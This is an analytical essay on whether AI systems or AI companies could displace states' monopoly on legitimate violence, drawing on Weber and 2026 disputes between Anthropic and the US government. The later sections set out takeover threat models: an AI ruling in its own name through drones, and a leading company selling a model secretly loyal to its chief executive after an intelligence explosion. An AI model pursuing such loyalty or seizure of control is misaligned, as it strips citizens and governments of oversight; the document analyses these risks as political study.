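# Whether AI systems could replace nation-states as holders of the monopoly on legitimate violence

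## What Weber's definition says and what replacing the state would mean

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined the modern state by its monopoly on legitimate violence. A state in this sense is the organisation that decides who may use physical force in a given territory and on what terms, and whose decisions most people there accept as rightful. Police forces, prisons, border posts and armies all depend on this monopoly. Jean Bodin in 1576 and Thomas Hobbes in 1651 had already argued for a single supreme authority, but political scientists now mostly work from Weber's wording.

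Until now, people have led and staffed every organisation that claimed a monopoly on legitimate violence. Weber had no reason to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or institutions that they run, could take the state's place and decide who belongs to a political community and when anyone may use force. The question arises now because AI systems can do a growing share of what officials do, from reading case files to steering aircraft. Some writers expect governments to take control of AI and become stronger. Others expect a leading AI company to overpower governments, or AI to take over from inside them, or the monopoly to break up so that nobody holds it. These writers disagree partly about facts and partly about what would count as replacing a state, which depends on what Weber meant.

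### The definition, part by part

Weber gave the short version of his definition in a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, during the German revolution. The printed lecture, *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), describes the state as a community of people that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. The longer version comes at the end of the opening chapter of *Economy and Society*, a treatise Weber left unfinished at his death. The English translation of its first part, *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), defines a state as a compulsory political association with continuous organisation, whose administrative staff successfully upholds a claim to that monopoly in enforcing its order, meaning its body of rules. Almost every word of this definition is a technical term that Weber had defined a few pages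 earlier.

Militias and separatist movements often claim a monopoly on force, but Weber counts only a claim that succeeds, and success depends on how people behave. Andreas Anter (2025), in *Max Weber's Degree-Based Concept of the State*, quotes a 1920 letter in which Weber wrote that the state is only the chance that particular kinds of human action will occur. On this view, taking over a state requires getting many people to keep acting in certain ways, or finding something that will act in their place.

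Weber picked physical force as the mark of the state because he could find no purpose that all states share. Their aims have ranged from feeding their subjects to patronising the arts. Anter (2014) gives the same explanation in *Max Weber's Theory of the Modern State*, arguing that the purposes change from one period to the next while the means stays constant. Weber regarded force as the state's last resort when other methods have failed, not as its main way of governing. By his definition, an AI system that taught every child, calculated every tax bill and ran every hospital would not be a state, even though it would do much of what modern governments do. A body that only settled who may use force would come much closer to being one.

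A state's rules also bind everyone in its territory, whether or not they agreed to them. Weber contrasts this with the voluntary association, whose rules bind only those who joined. He groups the church with the state, since people become members of it by birth, but the church enforces its rules differently, by granting or withholding religious benefits. An online platform with a billion users has no territory or police. It resembles the voluntary association, and its harshest penalty, exclusion, works rather like the church's withholding of benefits.

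In his 1919 lecture, Weber also discusses at length who owns the equipment that the state's staff use. A feudal vassal paid for his own men and arms, so his lord had to share power with him. Princes built the modern state by taking such means out of private hands, until no official personally owned the money he paid out or the war machines he controlled. If a police force relies on AI software that a company owns, hosts and can switch off, the government depends on that company much as the lord depended on his vassals, which does not fit Weber's account of the modern state.

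English writers use both "force" and "violence" because the German *Gewalt* covers both. The word "legitimate" also causes confusion. Weber glosses it as "considered to be legitimate", so he means a belief among the ruled that their rulers are entitled to rule, which a survey could in principle measure. Other writers use the word for a separate matter, whether rulers actually have a moral right to rule. *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025), for example, contrasts legitimate authority with the coercive power that a state may have without it.

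Weber thought people obey from fear, self-interest, or the lack of an acceptable alternative, as well as from belief in a ruler's legitimacy. He even allowed that a ruler with reliable guards and helpless subjects might stop claiming to be legitimate. But the guards would still need a reason to stay loyal, and he thought that reason would shape the whole regime. If machines that simply follow orders replaced some of the ruler's staff, only the remaining staff would need such a reason.

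### Why delegation leaves the monopoly intact

In Weber's account, other people and institutions have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it. A shopping centre guard may therefore wrestle a thief to the ground, or a householder fight off an attacker, without breaking the state's monopoly. LibreTexts' *Authority and Legitimate Violence*, a textbook summary, describes private force in general as compatible with the monopoly so long as its legitimacy comes from the state.

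Weber's example is a father who disciplines his children. The head of a household once held this power independently, and it sometimes included the power of life and death over children and slaves. In Weber's day, a father kept a remnant of it with the state's permission, which the state could narrow or withdraw.

So the monopoly is mainly a monopoly on licensing force. A state delegates when it lets another body or a machine use force or decide cases but keeps the power to take the task back. The delegate need not be human. If a legislature let software decide when a prison door opens or when a police robot may fire, and could repeal the law next year and enforce the repeal, the state would still hold its monopoly. Weber calls a group autocephalous if its head acts on the authority of the group's own rules, and heterocephalous if that authority comes from outsiders. Canada's provinces were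 heterocephalous in this respect when the central government appointed their governors. Software under delegation is also heterocephalous, however capable it is, because its authority comes from the state.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) directly challenges this picture. It argues that the power of autonomous AI neither derives from law or the state nor is authorised by them, and that AI sometimes bypasses the state except as a customer. The paper points to the spread of the data-analysis company Palantir and similar firms through government departments for healthcare, tax and defence.

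Weber distinguishes between power and authority. Power is the ability to get one's way despite resistance, on whatever basis. Authority exists where people obey a command because it is a command. A big bank that dictates terms to smaller banks has power over them, but in Weber's terms it would have authority only if it could give them orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. A software supplier inside a tax office looks like the bank, because the ministry signed a contract with it and can decline to renew it.

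A narrower version of the worry remains, because a right to cancel is of little use to a ministry that can no longer do the work itself. Weber described a similar problem with trained permanent officials, who he wrote generally get their way in the long run against the minister, their nominal superior, because they have the technical knowledge and the files. Any test of delegation therefore has to cover whether the state could take the task back in practice, as well as whether the law allows it to.

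### The grounds of legitimacy open to an AI

Weber sorted the beliefs that support rule into three types. People may accept an order because it has always existed (tradition), because they are devoted to a leader who seems to have exceptional gifts (charisma), or because they believe that enacted rules are legal and that the people those rules put in charge have a right to command (legality). Actual regimes mix the types.

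An AI would most obviously appeal to legal authority, under which people owe obedience to an impersonal order rather than to the person giving the command. Officials are chosen for their technical qualifications, treat everyone in the same situation alike, and ideally work without hatred or passion. Weber thought bureaucracy outperformed every other form of administration because it exercised control on the basis of knowledge. A defender of AI officials could accept all these standards and argue that software meets them better than any civil servant.

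However, bureaucratic rules do not fully account for the authority of those at the top. Officials get their authority from rules that somebody else made, but Weber observed that the head of a bureaucracy is never purely a bureaucrat; ministers and presidents need no technical qualification. An AI judge serving under a statute would have ordinary legal authority, but an AI that claimed to stand above the statutes would need another source of authority, unless a constitution had first granted it that authority.

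Charisma might give an AI system legitimacy. Weber uses the term for a quality that leads followers to treat someone as having superhuman, or at least exceptional, powers. Only the followers' view counts, so he includes Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while leaving open whether Smith was a swindler. A system that outplanned generals and found cures for diseases could well attract such devotion. But like any charismatic ruler, it would have to keep proving its powers. Drought or floods could force a Chinese emperor to do public penance, or even to abdicate, because people took them as signs that he lacked the virtue of a Son of Heaven.

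Weber was also writing about devotion to a person, and whether people can feel it towards a machine is an empirical question. His nearest precedent for rule by a machine is probably the oracle. Communities have let oracles or lots pick a ruler, and by tradition Saul became king of Israel this way. The new ruler's legitimacy rested on trust in the procedure. But the oracle only chose the ruler and did not govern.

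A newcomer can hardly base its legitimacy on tradition. An AI could still act in the name of a crown or an old constitution and draw on people's respect for it. Traditional rulers did something similar when they presented new law as old law they had just discovered.

### Membership, movement and the nation

Weber's account of the state covers the people it claims to bind as well as its use of force, though discussions of the monopoly tend to focus on force. The modern state's order binds its citizens, most of whom, Weber notes, "have obtained membership by birth", and to a large extent it also binds anyone else who acts in the territory. Weber classes states as corporate groups, which are social relationships that exclude outsiders or admit them by rule, and that have a head and usually a staff to enforce the group's order. A body with no say over its membership would not be a corporate group,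 and so would not be a state.

Because the state is a compulsory association, people become members at birth without their consent, whereas a company's customers choose to sign up and can leave. To take the state's place, an AI or a company would need the power to make people members without asking them, and to keep others out.

John Torpey's *Coming and Going* (2009) extends Weber's idea from force to movement. Marx had described how capitalists took the means of production from workers, who then depended on wages, and Weber described how the state took the means of violence out of private hands. Torpey adds that states also took over the legitimate means of movement, meaning the exclusive right to authorise and regulate it. He uses this history to argue that states "embrace" their populations, taking hold of people by identifying and registering them. He prefers this image to the common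 one of a state that "penetrates" society over time.

Passports and identity papers make membership enforceable, because a border guard cannot turn back foreigners without a way to identify them. Much of the state's control over people therefore depends on records. Whoever controlled the register of citizens would have much of the power over membership without commanding any soldiers, though someone would still have to guard the border.

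Weber's definition of the state does not mention nations. A nation-state is a state whose members count as one people, but there have been other kinds of state, such as Austria-Hungary, which contained many peoples. Weber thought that political rule sometimes helped create nations, and that the Dutch and the Germans became distinct partly because they lived in separate political units with their own official languages. Nation-states could disappear while the state survived, for instance if several countries put their police and armies under one government. An AI could also take over the monopoly on legitimate violence in France without making the French any less a nation. The question about AI concerns who holds that monopoly, and nation-states are relevant because they hold it now.

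Nation-states have not always held the monopoly on legitimate violence. Anter reports that Weber saw no state in the Middle Ages, when many largely independent lords each held their own powers.

### States that never had the monopoly

The main objection to Weber's definition is that many states do not meet it. Anter grants that large parts of Africa and Latin America have never established a monopoly on violence, though the countries there have ambassadors and seats at the United Nations. He recounts that the political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg argued in 1982 that Weber's concept does not work for African states. They proposed separating empirical statehood, which comes in degrees, from juridical statehood, which a country either has or lacks. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) formally models the gap between the two, with equilibria (stable situations) in which a state's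 recognition and diplomacy advance while its institutions at home stay weak.

If the objection holds, much of the world has no monopoly for an AI to take over. Anter replies that Weber never required a perfect monopoly. Weber spoke of a successful claim, and success comes in degrees. No state prevents all violence on its territory, so rulers have to keep renewing and enforcing the claim. Weber worked this out in 1919, while revolutionary and monarchist troops were facing each other in Munich.

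This is a fair reading of Weber, but if statehood comes in degrees, somebody has to say how much of a monopoly is enough, and nobody has found a satisfactory threshold. The sociologist Stefan Breuer, whom Anter discusses, wrote that a monopoly can no more be weakly developed than a person can be a little pregnant, but in later work he described its growth as a gradual process. If AI systems replaced a state, there might well be no particular date on which it happened.

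The distinction between empirical and juridical statehood is useful for the question about AI, although Anter finds it unconvincing and thinks it only creates new problems of method. A country could keep its flag, cabinet and seat at the United Nations long after control over force had passed to somebody else, so recognition by other governments is poor evidence about who holds the monopoly.

### Four outcomes and a police drone

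A state may use AI as a tool, for any number of tasks, and keep the ability to take each of them back. A company that controls AI may come to rule, with human executives in charge, as the English East India Company once ruled parts of India. An AI-run institution may make the binding decisions while human offices remain on paper. Or an AI may hold power openly and in its own name. (The monopoly could also break up altogether, which would bring back something like the Middle Ages as Weber saw them.)

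Weber called the state a relation of "men dominating men", so his wording fits badly with an AI that rules in its own name. One could refuse to call such a regime a state on these grounds, but that would not make the people living under it any freer.

Four questions distinguish these outcomes. Who can make decisions that no other body can overturn? When orders conflict, whose do armed people and armed machines follow? Who decides who counts as a member? And do people believe that whoever rules them has the right to do so?

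Suppose a city's police fly an armed drone. It follows a man who ran from a checkpoint, its software identifies him as someone with no right to be in the country, and it shoots him. A court then finds the shooting unlawful.

If AI is a tool of the state, the ruling holds, and the fleet stays on the ground once the interior minister grounds it. The software fired without waiting for a human, which may matter a great deal legally and morally but makes no difference to Weber's test. The man's status came from a register that officials keep under a citizenship statute. His family can contest the entry, and parliament can change the statute. Residents who are angry about the shooting are angry with the government, which they still regard as accountable for it.

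Suppose now that the company that built the drone holds the control keys. The minister orders the fleet down, but the company keeps it flying, and the army cannot step in because its own systems run on the same company's software. The company's executives then have the final say. (A supplier that only threatened to refuse its next contract would be bargaining hard, like Weber's bank.) The company might leave the citizenship register alone, or it might start using its own customer accounts in the register's place. Most residents would probably still believe in the elected government for some time. The company would then have force without legitimacy, and it would be tempted to govern in the government's name.

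An AI-run institution is harder to recognise from outside. Here the minister does ground the fleet, because the AI system that drafts the ministry's papers recommended it, and lets it fly again a month later when the system recommends that. Another AI system wrote the court's judgment, and a third keeps the register. Legally, every human office has its old powers. An observer could tell whether it has them in fact only if a minister or a judge rejected a recommendation and tried to enforce the rejection, because a minister who always agrees looks the same as one who has no choice. Weber's point about permanent officials applies here with more force, since the ministry may have nobody left who could check the advice. Residents would still believe that their government rules them, although its offices would no longer decide anything.

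An AI that ruled in its own name would have no minister above it. It would decide both who counted as an outsider and whether a drone was right to fire on them. Any remaining courts would sit with its permission, as private guards now work with the state's. A human ruler whom the people no longer believe in still needs guards who are willing to act, but an AI that commands drones needs far fewer, so it might control a territory completely while hardly anyone there thought it was entitled to rule. It would then have ended the state's monopoly without replacing the state in Weber's sense, because his definition requires a successful claim to legitimate force.

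## The view that states will take control of AI and keep the monopoly

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, and the economist and blogger Noah Smith argue that a state cannot tolerate a private power able to challenge its army, and that the companies building frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) may be becoming such a power. Both made the case in early March 2026, just after the US government broke with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over how the military could use them. If a drone company could keep its fleet flying after a minister had ordered it down, the state would have lost the final say over force. Thompson and Smith think no government would let a company gain that much power.

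### From nuclear weapons to AI companies

Thompson starts from the premise that law depends on power. In a passage that the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) quoted, Thompson observes that the United States can bomb Iran but cannot bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Some capabilities therefore limit what even the strongest state can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company had developed the bomb and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the US government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. To the extent that AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, he says, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military's.

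Thompson says that current models are obviously not that powerful yet. If they are becoming that powerful, he sees only two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Smith's Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes this argument at length and connects it to the monopoly on force. A state that a private militia could defeat would no longer be able to make laws or protect anyone. That is why Americans may own guns but not tanks with working main guns or nuclear bombs. Someone with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military but could destroy a city, and the military could not stop them. Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon,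 so Smith thinks a company that demands full control over it is asking for something no state grants.

He extends this argument to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If Anthropic alone had one and could still control it, Amodei would in effect rule the Earth, whether or not he wanted to. If several companies had one, their chief executives would be warlords, and the American and Chinese governments would take orders from them. No state, democratic or otherwise, could be expected to accept this.

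On this view, the state will subordinate or seize the companies that build frontier AI, because a state must be able to defeat any armed rival on its territory and frontier AI may give a company the means to become such a rival.

The first step is close to being true by definition, since Weber counts only a successful claim to the monopoly. But it tells us what a state needs in order to survive, and states do not always get what they need. Smith's own wording is careful on this point: he says it is unreasonable to expect a state not to *try* to seize frontier AI. He even tells AI companies that they must choose between submitting and attempting to overthrow the nation-state, which would be odd advice if the second course were impossible. The argument gives good grounds for expecting a struggle. To predict that the state wins, it needs a further premise, that governments will notice the danger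 while they still have the stronger hand. (Forethought, a research organisation, also considers a private firm the least likely candidate for a world government, though for its own reasons.)

The comparison with nuclear weapons has problems too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controls on nuclear weapons work, as far as they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals, especially other states, can match the leading models within months. One company is therefore less likely to stay far enough ahead to threaten an army, and a government that seized the leading company would soon face others with similar models, some of them abroad.

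Thompson also makes a democratic argument that Amodei should not decide how the military uses its tools, because voters elected the president and nobody elected Amodei. This argument is about who ought to decide, so it is distinct from the argument about power, which would apply equally to a dictatorship. Smith does apply the argument about power to the Chinese Communist Party. According to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson presents his main point as a description of how power works and does not endorse the way the government treated Anthropic.

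### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department did not treat the two limits as a security risk at that stage.

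In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats match Thompson's alternatives fairly well, since the Act would have forced Anthropic to submit and the designation could have ruined it. Judge Rita Lin later observed that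 the threats also contradict each other, because a company can hardly be both indispensable and a likely saboteur.

Amodei refused, although he wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had justified it, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said they were "very close".

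The accusation about a veto is the most serious one for Weber's question. If the army needed a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation, the supplier would hold part of the final say over force, whereas a state can buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses to sell its product for a particular purpose. Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted such a veto. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted in court linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

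Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the two limits in its usage policy. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Department that the company did not object to that use of Claude. Still, the real-time exception Michael described would have been awkward for any army. If officers had come to rely on phoning a company for permission, Hegseth's complaint would have had some merit.

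### Two laws and two rulings

The Department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Lin ruled on 27 August under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a proper hearing, and had no evidence that it was a likely saboteur. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

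Her ruling also dealt with what Anthropic could do to Claude once the military had it. The government had first claimed that the company might disable the model during a war, but by August it had backed away from this claim. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, and a new version is a separate model that the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

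The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that good intentions made no difference under this definition. Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old models forever.

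Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deception and subversion, and thought the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The judges' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Lin was describing a model already running on military systems, which its maker can no longer alter, while Katsas was thinking about the next model, which its maker will train as it chooses. A government could completely control the copy it uses today and still depend on the company for next year's model.

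The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now, while Lin's ruling set aside the designation under the other law. The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case,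 because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither of Thompson's outcomes has happened. Anthropic has kept its two limits and its chief executive, but it has lost a large customer. Thompson could fairly answer that his prediction does not apply until AI rivals the military. If so, the dispute is weak evidence for the prediction. It shows that an administration was willing to threaten a company with ruin over two contract terms, which suggests it would go further if it felt endangered.

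The dispute also shows that officials in different parts of a state can want different things from the same company. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how to work together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. The state kept the final say throughout, though Hegseth did not always have it. Anthropic took its case to court, and so accepted that judges, who are state officials, would settle the matter.

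### Ball's objection about property

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, accepts much of the government's complaint. In passages Noahpinion quotes, he says it does not sound right for private companies to limit the military's use of technology, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. But two administrations had agreed to them. Ball thinks the government should have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why.

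Instead, it threatened to cut Anthropic off from everyone who does business with the military, using a power that Ball says is reserved for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. He reads the threat as a warning to investors that they must do business on the government's terms or lose their business. He argues that private property, which he considers a core principle of the American republic, no longer exists if officials can take or ruin anything by saying that national security requires it. He later joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

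Smith replies that no state can give up its monopoly on force, so this is not a question of law, norms or private property. Smith's argument may explain why governments will act, but it does not answer Ball's objection, which is about the damage they do by acting. A government that breaks its own rules to keep control of a weapon may lose some of its legal authority, in Weber's sense, even if it succeeds. Lin's ruling and Henderson's dissent give the objection some legal support.

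Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on narrower grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to military operations and then keeps control over which lawful operations can use its product, because commanders cannot plan around that uncertainty. His objection is a reasonable ground for refusing to buy from Anthropic, but a much weaker one for telling defence contractors to stop using Claude in unrelated work, as Hegseth did in February.

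Smith's examples suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. A ban on private tanks applies to everyone, and buyers can know about it in advance. Smith wants the government to regulate AI as a weapon, partly because he fears that a lone individual could use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to make a deadly virus. If Congress passed a general law on who may own the most dangerous systems and on what terms, it could protect the monopoly without singling out a company that an official disliked. Owners would still lose some freedom, but few people think that property rights entitle a company to keep nuclear bombs. Ball's objection is strongest while AI is an ordinary military supply, and weaker if AI becomes the kind of weapon that Smith describes.

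### The Accord and the cryptography findings

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined a new agreement with the same administration. Companies signed the agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

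The Accord falls short of seizure. The government sets deadlines and the companies promise to meet them, but the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire the auditors. Still, all six companies, including one that was suing the government, thought it wise to sign. Thompson and Smith could see the Accord as an early step towards subordinating the companies to the state. Their view would have stronger support if a company missed a deadline and the government made it comply.

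The events of early December come closer to what they had in mind. Much of a state's power depends on secret communications, and a company that could read them would have an ability that armies and intelligence agencies badly want. On 5 December the two leading American labs published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

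The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, but said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

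Smith's theory implies that a government would want control of such a discovery. The NSA's reported request is consistent with this, as is the companies' decision to go to the government first. But the NSA only asked, and its request left the researchers and the models inside the companies. If the companies refuse and the government accepts the refusal, the view that states will take control of AI will look considerably weaker. If both companies pause, that would be harder to interpret, since they may have wanted to pause anyway.

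Even if the US government can control Anthropic and OpenAI, it may be unable to keep discoveries like this one from its rivals. This case illustrates the Knight Institute's point about bottlenecks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues against slowing research because nobody can assume such findings will stay inside one country or a few labs.

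### Renting the means of war

In *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*, Rupert Barrett-Taylor of the Alan Turing Institute and Matthew Ford of the Swedish Defence University think that states are already losing the monopoly, with their own consent. They say the change begins with how armed forces buy things. Governments have always bought weapons from private industry, but a navy owned a ship once it had paid for it. Armed forces now rent much of their data storage and software through subscriptions, and the provider keeps running the service.

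A targeting system may depend on cables, data centres, cloud servers and an AI model that belong to different companies, each with its own contract. Licences and software updates give these suppliers leverage over military operations. An expired key or a server failure could stop a system that soldiers need. The state keeps its legal authority to use force, but it depends on companies that answer to shareholders to exercise that authority, much as Weber's feudal lords depended on their vassals.

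Barrett-Taylor and Ford go further, claiming that a state cannot simply dismiss a platform provider as it could a mercenary, because the provider's infrastructure supports everything from tax collection to fighting. The Anthropic case partly contradicts them. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within about a week of Trump's order. The Department of War took longer. In early March it set a 180-day limit, which expired at the beginning of September, and on 25 September Huamani described the removal as still under way. But the Department could turn to OpenAI and others, so it could dismiss one supplier while still depending on the industry. Replacing a cloud provider that hosted most of its data would probably be much harder.

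This dependence also matters more when the supplier is foreign. Barrett-Taylor and Ford acknowledge that data centres are fixed in place and subject to local law. American police can enter an American data centre, and American courts can summon the company's executives. A European government that rents its military software from the same company has far less power over it. Thompson and Smith write about the United States, and their argument hardly applies to a state with no frontier AI company to seize. If AI strengthens the states at the core of the international system, as Stephen Sims expects, other states could remain formally sovereign but depend on foreign suppliers to use their own armies.

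### Public and private power together

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, reject the idea that either side will displace the other. They distinguish two senses of sovereignty, the supreme authority that states claim. As an institution, it is a status that states recognise in one another and deny to everyone else. Technology companies are richer than most countries, but none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. As a practice, sovereignty is what rulers do, such as fighting wars and collecting taxes, and governments have long had private help with many of these tasks.

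States want to control AI, so they regulate companies and restrict chip exports, but they also want to use AI to govern, and for that they need the same companies. The European Union has presented American technology firms as a threat to its digital sovereignty while working with them to build a "sovereign cloud". India's government has said that the country must have sovereign AI, and Nvidia, the American chipmaker, markets its chips as a way for countries to get it. The clearest example of a state asserting itself is China, which forced out Jack Ma, the former head of the technology company Alibaba. Srivastava and Bullock expect states and companies to continue both cooperating and clashing, and they suggest that relying on private partners does not in itself make a state less sovereign.

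This describes 2026 rather well. Within about eight months, the US government fought Anthropic in court, worked with it on Mythos, signed an accord with it and received its cryptography findings. Someone expecting simple nationalisation or a corporate takeover would not have predicted this mix of conflict and cooperation.

But the account is difficult to test, because almost any mixture of cooperation and conflict would fit it. It also does little to explain who prevails when the two sides want incompatible things, which is the central question under Weber's definition. Two partners can share work for decades without anyone learning which of them has the final say, because they never disagree about something both consider vital. Hegseth's ultimatum was informative because it involved such a disagreement. The government wanted the limits gone, Anthropic would not remove them, and the government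 could still end the relationship and have its soldiers use something else.

### Signs that a state has lost control of a supplier

A company can turn down a contract or defeat a ministry in court without taking anything from the state. Anthropic's victory before Lin mattered only because the government could be expected to obey a judge. The clearest evidence that a state had lost control would be a company openly defying a lawful order and the state giving up on enforcing it. If a court ordered a company to hand over a model, the company refused, and the police never went to its offices, the company would have the final say over the model, even though the state still had its laws.

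Dependence would usually show up earlier. A government could measure it by estimating how long its forces could operate if a supplier cut them off. The 180 days that the Department of War allowed for removing Claude are a rough guide, but they probably understate the problem, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover and other American companies wanted the work. An army could be in a much worse position if its supplier refused to help and no rival had a comparable model.

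The military's control over a model also depends on where it runs. If the military has a tested copy on servers it controls, the company cannot interfere during an operation. If the company hosts the model and can change or withdraw it, officers need the company's continuing consent, whatever the contract says. Katsas's worry about future versions would remain in both cases, unless the government could train a replacement or buy one from another supplier.

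Governments can also lose control through ignorance. US officials learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI told them. Thompson's and Smith's prediction depends on the state acting while it is still the stronger party, and the state would miss that chance if a company could read military communications for a year without telling anyone. Independent inspection would reduce this risk, though inspectors who report to the government may be more useful than auditors hired by the companies.

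The hardest case to detect would be a government that had stopped giving orders it expected a supplier to resist. Internal papers might show that a minister had dropped a plan for fear of losing access to a model. The lawsuits over Claude made some of the Department's emails and memoranda public, but a government afraid of its supplier would try hard to keep any dispute out of court.

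## The view that the leading AI company could overpower states

Thompson and Smith expect governments to bring AI companies under their authority while armies are still stronger than the companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how a government could miss that chance. In this argument, a company starts with no soldiers and perhaps no wish to rule. It is slightly ahead of its rivals when progress in AI suddenly speeds up, and some months later the state cannot defend itself without the company's help.

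### How police and armies could come to rely on one company

Cotra first argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and patch security holes before attackers find them. Auditors may need it if AI-run fraud becomes too fast and subtle for people to follow. If intelligent drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, keeping murder under control may take AI surveillance and drone police. Eventually every army would rely on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

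This alone gives no single company much power, because an army could buy from several. The next step in the argument is an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, and customers can switch between their models fairly easily. But if AI made research many times faster, a company that was a few months ahead at the start could make years' worth of progress before its nearest rival sped up. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leading company's systems would then be vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

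At that point only one supplier could protect the police and the army, even from its own products. Cotra writes that we might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could sell the government a model that was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

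Armies already depend on single companies for some things. Tewari (2026), in *Will Tech Oligarchies Be The Death Of The Nation-state?*, describes Ukrainian drone operators who relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and found that their drones lost the connection when they flew faster than about 160 kilometres per hour. The Pentagon could turn to Claude's rivals, but in the situation Cotra describes, no other supplier would have a model good enough to use.

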